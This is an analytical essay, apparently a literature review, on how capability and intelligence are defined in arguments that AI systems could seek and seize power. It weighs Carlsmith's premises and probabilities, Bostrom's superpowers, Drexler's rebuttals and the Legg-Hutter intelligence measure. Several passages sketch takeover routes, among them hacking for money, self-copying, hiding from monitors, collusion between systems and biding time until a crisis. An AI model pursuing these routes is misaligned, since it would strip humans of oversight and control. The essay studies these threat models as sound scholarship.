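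Evolutionary theory has faced a similar complaint about the phrase "survival of the fittest". If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that survive and reproduce, the phrase just means that the survivors survive. Mills and Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, replied that fitness is a propensity, a disposition like fragility, so an organism can be fit even if it happens to die young. In a standard example from this debate, lightning kills one of two identical twins in a forest, and the other goes on to have children. The twins were equally fit despite having different numbers of offspring, because they had the same traits in the same environment.

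Fitness in this sense is distinct from actual survival, so it can help explain why some organisms survive and others don't. Mills and Beatty used it to reconstruct evolutionary explanations on the philosopher Carl Hempel's model, in which an event is explained by deriving it from laws and particular facts. They concluded that the charges of circularity were mistaken. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the same approach and describes fitness as a probabilistic ability, based on heritable physical traits, to survive and reproduce in particular environments and populations over a given number of generations.

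Other philosophers think this still leaves the slogan uninformative, because "organisms with a greater propensity to survive will tend to survive" doesn't tell us much. But they point out that Darwin's theory doesn't depend on the slogan. The theory includes the claim that some organisms really are fitter than others, and biologists can explain why by describing their traits. For example, dark moths did well in the sooty woods of industrial England because birds found them hard to see against the bark.

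People could make the survivors' mistake about AI by treating control as proof of capability. If they called whichever system took charge the most capable one, saying that the most capable system took charge would add nothing. Carlsmith's definition avoids this, because testers can check, before a system has gained any power, whether it is better at hacking than any human. The disempowerment definition is more like fitness, because it describes a propensity towards the outcome we want to explain. Saying "it took over because it was able to take over" rules out the possibility that humans simply handed control to a helpless system, but little else.

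Carlsmith's definition does a little better because being good at a task is a step removed from gaining power. Still, "it gained power because it had advanced capability" isn't a satisfying explanation until someone says which task the system was good at and what happened next. For example, it might have found a flaw in a currency exchange's software, stolen some money, and rented computers to run more copies of itself. Chemists similarly improved on the dormitive virtue when they isolated morphine from opium, and later researchers found the brain receptors it binds to. Carlsmith provides most of the explanation elsewhere in his report, where he lists such mechanisms, including hacking, buying labour, developing weapons and hiding from human monitors, along with things that could go wrong for the system.

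### Intelligence in more than one sense

An argument equivocates if it looks valid only because a word changes meaning partway through. Critics have argued that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses three different concepts of intelligence. When Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system could hack, plan strategy and manipulate people, intelligence covers nearly all human cognitive abilities. When he argues that it could improve itself faster and faster, intelligence is a single quantity that can go up or down. When he argues that it could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Each claim may be plausible in its own sense of the word, but the argument needs all of them to be true of the same system.

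Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge by distinguishing two concepts of intelligence. They take the standard argument to have two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"). They think the claim about control is true of general intelligence, which is a greater degree of the intelligence humans have, and the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

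Müller and Cannon then try using one concept of intelligence throughout. A generally intelligent system should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, since humans can, so they doubt that it could have just any goal. A purely instrumental system might be like AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go but threatens nobody because it can't consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent or seizing the electricity supply. They ask why a system that can think about all that wouldn't also think about whether winning at Go is worth it. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

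Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that wants paperclips can consider whether to protect ecosystems instead, but it still wants paperclips while deciding. It will therefore judge the options by how many paperclips they lead to, and will nearly always keep its old goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal. He also leaves some questions about objective moral truth unsettled, but doesn't think they undermine the argument.

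Bales and colleagues add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without first examining and giving up their goals. If general intelligence and dangerous goals often go together in humans, it isn't clear why they would rarely do so in AI. Müller and Cannon's example of the general seems to support this reply, because she can step back from the battle and see the whole war while still wanting to win the war.

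An argument can make a related shift between claims even when the meaning of "intelligence" stays the same. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a "switcheroo" in how people use the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's original arguments support the modest claim that a system could in theory combine high intelligence with hostile or indifferent goals. They don't establish how likely people are to build such a system, and treating them as if they did exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

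Carlsmith mostly avoids these problems. None of his premises mentions intelligence, he defines an APS system only once, and he discusses separately how likely such systems are to have bad objectives. Bales and colleagues also say that the argument about power-seeking doesn't depend on a unified notion of general intelligence. But a reader can still imagine different systems at different premises. At premise 1 they might imagine a program that is superhuman at hacking and not much else, and think it very likely that someone could build it. By premise 5 they might be imagining a superintelligence that nobody could resist. Their probabilities would then be too high, even though the written argument would look consistent.

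### What happens to the probabilities

In 2021, Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is the source of his estimate of about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit the premises. He also warned that the numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

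He didn't take success in gaining power for granted. He gave premise 5 a 40% chance given premises 1 to 4, so he thought people would more likely than not keep control. If his definition had guaranteed premise 5, he should have given it 100%, and the overall probability would have been 12.8%. In a shorter version of the argument with three premises, he gives a 20% chance that deployed systems of the dangerous kind would disempower humans on a catastrophic scale.

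The table below compares Carlsmith's figures with those that would result from the disempowerment definition. The 95% for premise 5 in the lower two rows is invented, and the other premises keep his values unless the table shows otherwise.

| | Premise 1 | Premises 2 to 4 together | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures | 65% | 20.8% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Disempowerment definition throughout | 27% | 20.8% | 95% | 95% | 5.1% |
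| Carlsmith's definition for premise 1, disempowerment definition for premise 5 | 65% | 20.8% | 95% | 95% | 12.2% |

If we raise premise 5 to 95% because the systems are by definition able to disempower humanity, we have to lower premise 1 to about 27% to keep the overall estimate the same. The lower figure is reasonable because such systems are harder to build than APS systems. In the bottom row, someone equivocates by keeping the 65% that Carlsmith gave for APS systems while judging premise 5 for much more dangerous systems. This more than doubles the estimate without any new evidence about AI.

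Splitting a premise shouldn't change the total either. Suppose premise 1 started from a neutral threshold, such as outperforming people at 90% of the tasks on a list, and still required planning and strategic awareness. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 75% chance that people will be able to build systems that pass the threshold by 2070. The bridging premise is that, if so, they will also be able to build systems with advanced capability, and suppose its probability is 80%. Multiplying the two gives 60%.

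The missing five percentage points come from worlds in which nobody can build a system that passes the neutral threshold, but people can build one that has advanced capability anyway, such as a brilliant hacker that is bad at most other things. If such systems are feasible in 20% of the remaining worlds, we get:

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65

So premise 1 still has a probability of 65%, and if the later probabilities are the same in both kinds of world, the total is still 5.1%. If we had left out the brilliant hackers, the total would have been 4.7%.

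The split lets people disagree about the bridging premise directly. Suppose a critic thinks that being good at most tasks is weak evidence of being good at the ones that grant power, and gives the bridging premise only 40%. Premise 1 then falls to 35% and the total to about 2.8%. This change is legitimate because the critic disagrees about what AI systems will be able to do. Rewording the premise should not by itself cause the same drop.

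A new definition can also legitimately change the product by changing which routes to catastrophe are counted. Suppose premise 1 uses the full-automation definition and still requires planning and strategic awareness. With invented figures of 45% for premise 1 and 50% for premise 5, and Carlsmith's figures for the rest, the product is 4.4%. This covers only catastrophes in worlds where full automation is feasible, so it doesn't show that the risk has fallen from 5.1%.

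Carlsmith's 65% also includes worlds where people can build APS systems but can't automate nearly everything. If we give such worlds a probability of 20%, and premise 5 a probability of 17.5% within them, they contribute the other 0.7 percentage points, and the total is again 5.1%. A person's choice of definition shouldn't change their estimate for all routes together, but the product of the premises covers only the routes that fit the definition.

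For the same reason, Carlsmith says that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. It leaves out power-seeking by systems that aren't APS systems, and he mentions that people might also deploy dangerous systems by accident, or develop them out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Bales and colleagues describe two routes to power that don't require a system to be better than humans at anything. Software is easy to copy, so a huge number of merely competent systems could gain power by cooperating. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for example if a military put AI systems in charge of its drones. If those systems flew no better than human pilots and had no other superhuman skill, they would lack advanced capability, and a catastrophe they caused would not be part of the 5%.

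## Why outperforming people need not give a system power

An AI system can have advanced capability without gaining any power, just as people can hand power to systems that have no superhuman skill. Suppose a company owns a system that designs better batteries than any human engineer. To conclude that this system could gain control over people, we have to infer four things. Some of the power from better batteries must go to the system, not just to the company. The system must be able to beat whole organisations with good tools, not just the best engineer. Its skill must still bring power later, when many others own similar systems. And it must be able to get and keep power when people try to stop it.

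### Who gets the power

Carlsmith's definition covers tasks that grant significant power, but it doesn't specify who receives that power. When a chemist at a drug company discovers a valuable drug, the company usually owns the patent and the chemist gets a salary, while an AI system doing the same work would get neither the patent nor a salary.

Owners could become very powerful this way. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a small group with enough AI workers could take over governments and other institutions, or grow so rich that those institutions no longer mattered. Most people would then lose their political power to other people, whereas Premise 5 describes AI systems disempowering nearly everyone through their own power-seeking.

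How much power the owner can keep depends on the task. A company can take a battery design and build the battery without the system that designed it. Stolen money goes to whoever controls the account it ends up in, which could be the system that stole it. A very persuasive system could start by persuading its owner. So the power a task gives is less likely to go to the system in research and engineering than in hacking and persuasion, though Carlsmith's definition treats these tasks alike.

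Carlsmith describes one way even a researcher could gain influence. In his example, scientists create a new species of chimpanzee much more intelligent than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving intellectual problems. The chimps can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and work out excellent military and political strategies. They don't care about helping humans for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food and entertainment.

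Carlsmith thinks that people would find it increasingly hard to leave the chimps in the laboratory. If a new pandemic broke out and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, there would be strong pressure to let them. Some politicians would use the chimps to win elections, and politicians who refused would lose. As people relied on the chimps for more, the chimps would get opportunities to take power, even if they had cooperated sincerely at the start. People would give the chimps influence in exchange for what they can do, so the chimps would not need to break out.

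The example is persuasive about some uses but not others. If the chimps pass a vaccine design through a slot in the wall, and human scientists test it and make it, the chimps gain very little. They gain influence when people can't check their work, or when checking takes too long, as it might in an election campaign or a war. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that competition would push people to hand over strategic decisions. An AI adviser can set out several options with their likely costs, benefits and risks, and a person can then choose. This works as long as choosing takes little time compared with everything else and the adviser describes the options honestly.

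### Individuals and organisations

A system that outperforms the best individual humans may still be weaker than an organisation. For example, a system slightly better than the best human hacker might fail to break into a bank whose security department has 200 staff and its own AI tools.

Organisations don't always beat individuals, though. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Choosing a chess move is hard to divide among thousands of people, unlike searching a bank's software for flaws. Carlsmith similarly says in a footnote that organisations do especially well at work people can do in parallel. He adds that organisations remain limited by the abilities of the humans in them, and that AI systems could form groups and use technology too.

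The obvious way for a system to match an organisation is to run many copies of itself. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates how many copies could run. It assumes a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer, but isn't much smarter than people. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. This is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers.

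If this is right, a system might not need to outperform the best humans. But the power comes from the number of copies, computing hardware and coordination, none of which is part of the definition of advanced capability. The company that owns the computers also decides how many copies to run and what they work on. Cold Takes assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies work together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. Carlsmith, who is more cautious about growth, says it matters a lot whether a system is in a position to scale up its abilities, which may take computing hardware, data, and trial and error in the real world.

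### Bostrom's six superpowers

Nick Bostrom sets a much higher standard than Carlsmith does. In *Superintelligence*, he describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, lists what each would be for:

| Superpower | How it would help a system take control |
|---|---|
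| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support and getting people to act as it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
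| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom's list of skills is similar to Carlsmith's examples of tasks that grant power, but Bostrom chooses the skills for their use in a takeover. He also thinks a system could use one skill to gain others. For example, a system that is very good at AI research might give itself social skills.

The main difference is how good the system has to be. A system has one of Bostrom's superpowers only if its capabilities in that area "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". Such a system must therefore outperform the best organisation in that area, not just the best person.

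Two systems therefore cannot have the same superpower at once. If two systems both had the hacking superpower, each would have to be better at hacking than everyone else combined, including the other, and they cannot each be better than the other.

### Elephants and mice

Bostrom's standard is so high that we need a reason to expect a system to reach it. He starts from the claim that humans came to dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in their brains. If a small improvement did so much, a much larger one might do far more.

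In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) criticises the inference from greater intelligence to greater power. He points out that brains grew much larger and more complex before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligent system and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant's brain is much larger than a mouse's, but elephants don't rule over mice.

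Davis's point works against anyone who thinks that power always grows in proportion to intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that Bostrom doesn't need so strong a claim, and that the claim would be trivial if "intelligence" just meant a certain kind of power. But the reply recommends using the word in roughly this way, for the kind of power that doesn't depend on an agent's physical strength or the details of its environment. More intelligence would then mean more power of that kind, but it still isn't obvious that it would bring control over anyone.

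The reply is stronger on speed. Davis says that running faster only saves time, since a machine that is ten times slower can do the same work in ten times as long. MIRI replies that saving time is what should worry us. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Elephants and mice don't differ in speed of thought by anything like this much, so comparing them may tell us little about AI.

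Faster thinking doesn't speed up everything. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times faster would cut the nine years to about five minutes, but the project would still take a year, so it would go only about ten times faster. MIRI acknowledges this kind of limit, giving the example of a discovery that first requires a huge particle accelerator. People could more easily monitor a system that had to build one.

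Another possible explanation of human power is culture. Humans can store what they learn and pass it on, and *Superintelligence 8* asks why we should credit general intelligence rather than this more specific ability. Our ancestors 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours and far less control over the world, though they had already spread across most of the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If culture is what matters, this partly supports Davis, because intelligence wouldn't be enough by itself. But that isn't very reassuring when AI systems learn from a large part of what humans have written, since they start with much of the culture that humans took thousands of years to build.

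Carlsmith's chimpanzee example suggests a different reply to Davis. The chimps can offer vaccines and election victories in exchange for influence, while an elephant has nothing to offer a mouse. Intelligence can therefore bring power in a society that trades and delegates, even if it didn't bring much among animals that do neither. This supports the claim that a large gain in intelligence could bring a large gain in power, but not that it must.

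### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Someone could grant that AI systems will be enormously more capable than people and still deny that any of them will have a superpower. Drexler separates two things that are easy to confuse. A "supercapability" is a strategically relevant capability that is enormous by present standards. A "superpower" in Bostrom's sense is a capability far beyond that of everyone else at the time, including other superintelligent systems. (Bales and colleagues use "supercapability" a little differently, for high capability at tasks useful for gaining power.)

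Drexler thinks superintelligence would reliably produce supercapabilities. Superpowers also require one system to be far ahead of the others, which might never happen. One laboratory might have a system that can break into any computer in the world. If every other laboratory then got a copy and used it to find and repair flaws, the original system would keep its supercapability but lose its superpower, even though the system itself hadn't changed. Bostrom's superpowers therefore fail the test of changing only the world.

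Advanced capability is closer to a supercapability, though Carlsmith's threshold is much lower than "enormous". But because his definition is tied to "today's world", it doesn't cover what a system will gain by performing the same tasks later. An ordinary laptop could break ciphers that the German army relied on in 1943. It would have given its owner a great deal of power that year, but it gives no such power now because no army uses those ciphers.

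A large advantage may also be temporary, because rivals can catch up, and whoever has it may not use it to take over. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives the example of nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union developed its own. In theory, the Americans could have used those four years to make themselves an unchallengeable world government, and there was serious discussion of their options, but they didn't do it.

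Drexler writes that in a prepared world, "mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers." He expects many research groups to develop advanced AI using many tools, so that the world's total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single system. Developers could also have systems of similar ability check one another. He argues that people could use very capable AI services to prepare defences before any dangerous agent exists. One group of systems would look for ways to attack, another would design defences, and the people running the exercise could favour the attackers to leave a margin of safety. They would then put the best defences in place with plenty of resources, and monitor anyone who might be gathering the means for an attack.

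The word "prepared" is an important qualification. Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch and sets aside difficult questions about what people would want and agree to do. He points out that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. But these proofs don't cover an employee who gives away a password. He also accepts that a developer that used AI to speed up AI research might gain a large lead over everyone else, which could give it a decisive strategic advantage.

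Carlsmith shares the concern about speed. Suppose, for simplicity, that capability is a single number and that one developer is three months ahead of its rivals. If capability doubles every year, this lead makes the developer's system about 19% more capable than theirs. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system eight times as capable. Faster improvement therefore makes it less safe to assume that rivals will offset one another's power.

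Rival AI systems also protect people only if they don't collude. Cold Takes argues that a balance of power between companies or governments wouldn't help if their AI systems had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them. Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent such collusion by using systems that differ in knowledge, abilities and roles. Neither denies that AI systems may be very capable, but they disagree about whether the systems would work together, which depends on how people build them and how much the systems have in common.

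### Getting power and keeping it

Even a system with a real opportunity to gain power may fail. Carlsmith, citing Drexler, says the outcome depends on both the system's capability and the strength of the opposition. He also warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable". A system might write better military plans than any general and still be unable to foresee how its enemies would react.

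Some attempts to gain power would be easy to stop. In Carlsmith's example, a laboratory notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove. Secrecy therefore matters a lot, but it limits what a system can do, since a factory would be harder to hide than a bank account held through a shell company.

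People also learn from failures, so serious attempts by AI systems to take power wouldn't be independent of each other. If they were, and people had a 90% chance of detecting and reversing each one, the chance of reversing all of 20 attempts would be only about 12% (0.9^20). But Carlsmith expects that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, which would make later attempts harder. He points out that accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the US.

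But systems can learn too, or developers can replace them with more capable ones. A system that understands its situation well is less likely to make an attempt to gain power that will fail. It might behave well for years after deployment and act only when something, such as a crisis caused by other AI systems, gives it a better chance. Fewer failed attempts could therefore mean that systems have become safer or that they have become better at waiting.

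Success could also be partial. Carlsmith mentions compromises in which humans share power with systems that they can't remove, or could remove only with unacceptable losses. He doubts that such arrangements would be stable if the systems had long-term goals, since the systems would then have reasons to keep gathering power.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. He uses "power" in Carlsmith's wide sense, so AI systems can gain power without people losing it. A system that earned a billion dollars by selling medicines would gain power, and its customers might also be better able to pursue their own goals.

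### Three cases

Suppose a system makes every important scientific discovery for a decade, and its owner publishes each one immediately. The system is very capable at research, but it gains no control over anyone. A task can therefore give power without giving it to the system that performs it. The owner doesn't gain much advantage either, because everyone can read the results, and most of the power goes to whoever has the factories and armies to use them. If the owner stopped publishing, the owner would gain power, but the system still wouldn't. The system would gain power only if it could use discoveries itself. For example, it might control a laboratory and keep some results secret, or people might build its designs without being able to check them for hidden flaws.

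A system could be more persuasive than any human in blind trials, where nobody knows who wrote the messages, yet have little power in a later society that has learned to distrust machine writing, where people stop reading once they see that a message came from a machine. The system would still have the skill that the trials measured, but we couldn't infer its power in that society from the power it would have today, because the audience has changed. It could still gain power if it could pass as human or pay human spokespeople to deliver its messages. It might not need the public at all if a president privately trusted its advice.

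The last case is a world with 1,000 equally capable systems, each working for a different company or government. Whenever one finds a way to make money or break into a computer, the others soon copy it or block it. Each system outperforms every human, but none gets far ahead of the rest. The inference from today's world fails here too, because each system's rivals have the same skills. It could hold again if one system got far enough ahead, or if some form of attack were much easier than defending against it. Equal skill doesn't protect anyone if one system can release a virus faster than the other 999 can make a vaccine.

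Even if no single system had power over people, the systems could gain it together, perhaps without cooperating very closely. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth. A thousand systems could keep one another in check indefinitely while people lost control to them as a group, just as the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union did not benefit chimpanzees.

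## Formal definitions of capability across all tasks

Skill and power don't always go together, so a measure of skill that doesn't mention power would be useful. The list of 1,000 tasks imagined earlier is one such measure, but somebody had to choose the tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that choice by including every task that a computer could set.

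"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" collects definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condenses them into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A nearly identical definition led Patel to call Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. But the paper then turns the phrase into a formula, to which his objection does not apply.

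### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any game or problem fits this pattern. Chess, for example, could be an environment that pays 1 for a win and nothing for a loss. The agent's score is:

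Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
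- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

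Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. (Real ones would need far longer programs.) The first rewards the agent for pressing the left button, the second rewards it for alternating between left and right, and the third is chess. One agent learns simple patterns, and the other is a superb chess program that can't do much else.

| Environment | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
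|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternate | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.0125, or about 0.66. The chess program scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.125, or about 0.28. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

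### Where wealth and office go

The agent in this formula is only a rule for choosing actions. Its bank balance, job and army all belong to the environment. For Stalin, ruling the Soviet Union and being a prisoner in a Soviet camp are two different environments. The sum already includes both, with weights that don't depend on where he actually is, so sending him to the camp leaves his score unchanged. The informal phrase "achieving goals" doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't specify a starting position.

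Some environments in E reward the agent for dominating other agents and some reward it for sitting still, so a high score doesn't imply that the agent controls anything. A high score does amount to power in Carlsmith's wide sense, because it reflects skills that help with many different goals.

Computing hardware is harder to separate from the agent than other resources are. The formula does not account for how much hardware the agent needs to choose its actions. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of precomputed answers, as long as it performs well. But if a company moves a chess program to a slower computer and the program can no longer look as many moves ahead, it will choose different moves. The formula then treats it as a different agent, which may get a different score, even though the company changed only the hardware.

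Speed affects a system's universal intelligence less than it affects what the system can do in the world. In the formula, the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits as long as the agent needs. A system that took a century over every decision could have the same universal intelligence as one that took a second, although only the faster system could fight a war.

### Why some tasks must count for more

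Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. Some environments must therefore count more than others, though it may seem arbitrary that pressing a button counts four times as much as chess. A finite number of problems can be weighted equally, but then every agent gets the same score.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms, including random search, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The result applies to problems in which an algorithm looks for the best of a finite number of options by examining them one at a time, and it compares algorithms by the number of different options each has examined. An algorithm that moves toward worse options therefore finds the best one as quickly, on average, as an algorithm that moves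 toward better ones.

To see why, imagine ten closed boxes, each containing a whole number from 1 to 10. We open the first nine and find the numbers 1 to 9 in order, so most of us would bet that the last box contains 10. But ten arrangements begin this way, one for each number the last box could contain. If all ten billion possible arrangements are equally likely, the last box is no more likely to contain 10 than any other number. A strategy that relies on patterns gains when they continue but loses just as much when they break. The same reasoning applies to Legg and Hutter's agents. If every possible response to every action is equally likely, nothing an agent has seen can help it choose.

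Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the no-free-lunch result to hold, which is roughly that shuffling the contents of the boxes never makes an arrangement more or less likely. They argue that problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a map of the Alps is much more likely to be accurate than a map with the same heights scattered at random. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the uniform average is a tool for proving theorems, not a recommended belief about real problems.

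The no-free-lunch theorems show that "better across all tasks" means nothing until someone decides how much each task counts. They don't rule out general intelligence, and Legg and Hutter reply to critics that their own measure doesn't weight tasks uniformly.

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but we would think that answer perverse. If intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations, a test of it should usually reward that preference.

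*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. It is also unclear how much a preference for simplicity helps. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), it is enough for learning from data that really are simple. The gain is much smaller in search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that some search algorithms beat others when simple problems count for more, but also that, under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm finds the optimum much faster than random search. A problem can be simple to describe and still hard to search. Finding the single spike on a flat plain is one example.

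### Choosing the language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a "reference machine", an idealised computer that fixes the language. Changing the machine changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program written for one machine can run on another with a translator. But each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a 10-bit difference changes it by a factor of 1,024.

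Suppose we switch the toy example to a language in which chess is a built-in command. Chess now takes 1 bit, alternating still takes 2, and pressing left takes 3. The learner's score falls to 0.36 and the chess program's rises to 0.58, which reverses their ranking even though both agents play as before.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They construct a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on one environment, in which the agent's first action sends it to "heaven" (the maximum reward forever) or "hell" (no reward ever again). An agent scores above 0.999 if it starts with the right action and below 0.001 otherwise, however cleverly it behaves in all the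 other environments.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows that any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, can get almost the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence score if the reference machine is chosen to favor it. Another choice of machine gives a score close to zero to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. The paper concludes that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

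The choice of universal Turing machine matters less when the task is only to predict. A predictor that starts with a bad choice makes a limited number of extra mistakes, because it keeps correcting itself from the data. But an agent that starts out convinced that an action leads to the lowest possible reward forever may never try that action, and so may never learn that it was wrong.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude rigged ones, Leike and Hutter report, though they agree that their own rigged machines are unnatural. One suggestion is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translators. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and a rigged machine's translators can also be very short. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI follow any chosen policy, however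 foolish, as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than a set fraction of the maximum reward. If the fraction is a thousandth, this machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

Capability can therefore be defined without reference to power, because we can choose a language and measure the length of programs in it without considering power. But someone could also choose the language with power in mind. If wars, elections and banking software were very short programs in that language, skill at those tasks would dominate the score, and Legg and Hutter's formula would become a power-based definition.

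### A high score and success on Earth

Even with a sensible programming language, a system's universal intelligence score might predict very little about its power over people. Suppose the shortest program describing human society, as an AI system would encounter it, is 1,000 bits long. Human society then has a weight of 2^(−1000) in the score, which is less than 10^(−300). A system that failed at everything it tried among humans would lose at most that much from its score.

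An agent can also score low across all environments and still do well in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI in our environment because they start out knowing a lot about it. Google's self-driving system, for example, would drive a car better than AIXI, but would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans, who control most of what happens on Earth, might not score very highly either, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

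Agents that learn quickly in simple environments may plausibly also tend to do well in human society, but this is another bridging premise, and the formula gives no evidence for it. The score is also impossible to compute exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Any real test has to estimate the score from a limited sample of environments.

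### Learning efficiently

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills. The definition of intelligence has four parts: scope, the range of tasks that count; priors, what the system knew before it began; experience, the practice it has had; and generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the new task differs from anything the system has prepared for.

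Chollet's measure of intelligence adjusts for prior knowledge and experience because a system with unlimited amounts of either can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle an unfamiliar one. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. By this measure, the first is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge, but it might not be if programmers had given it a manual of good strategy.

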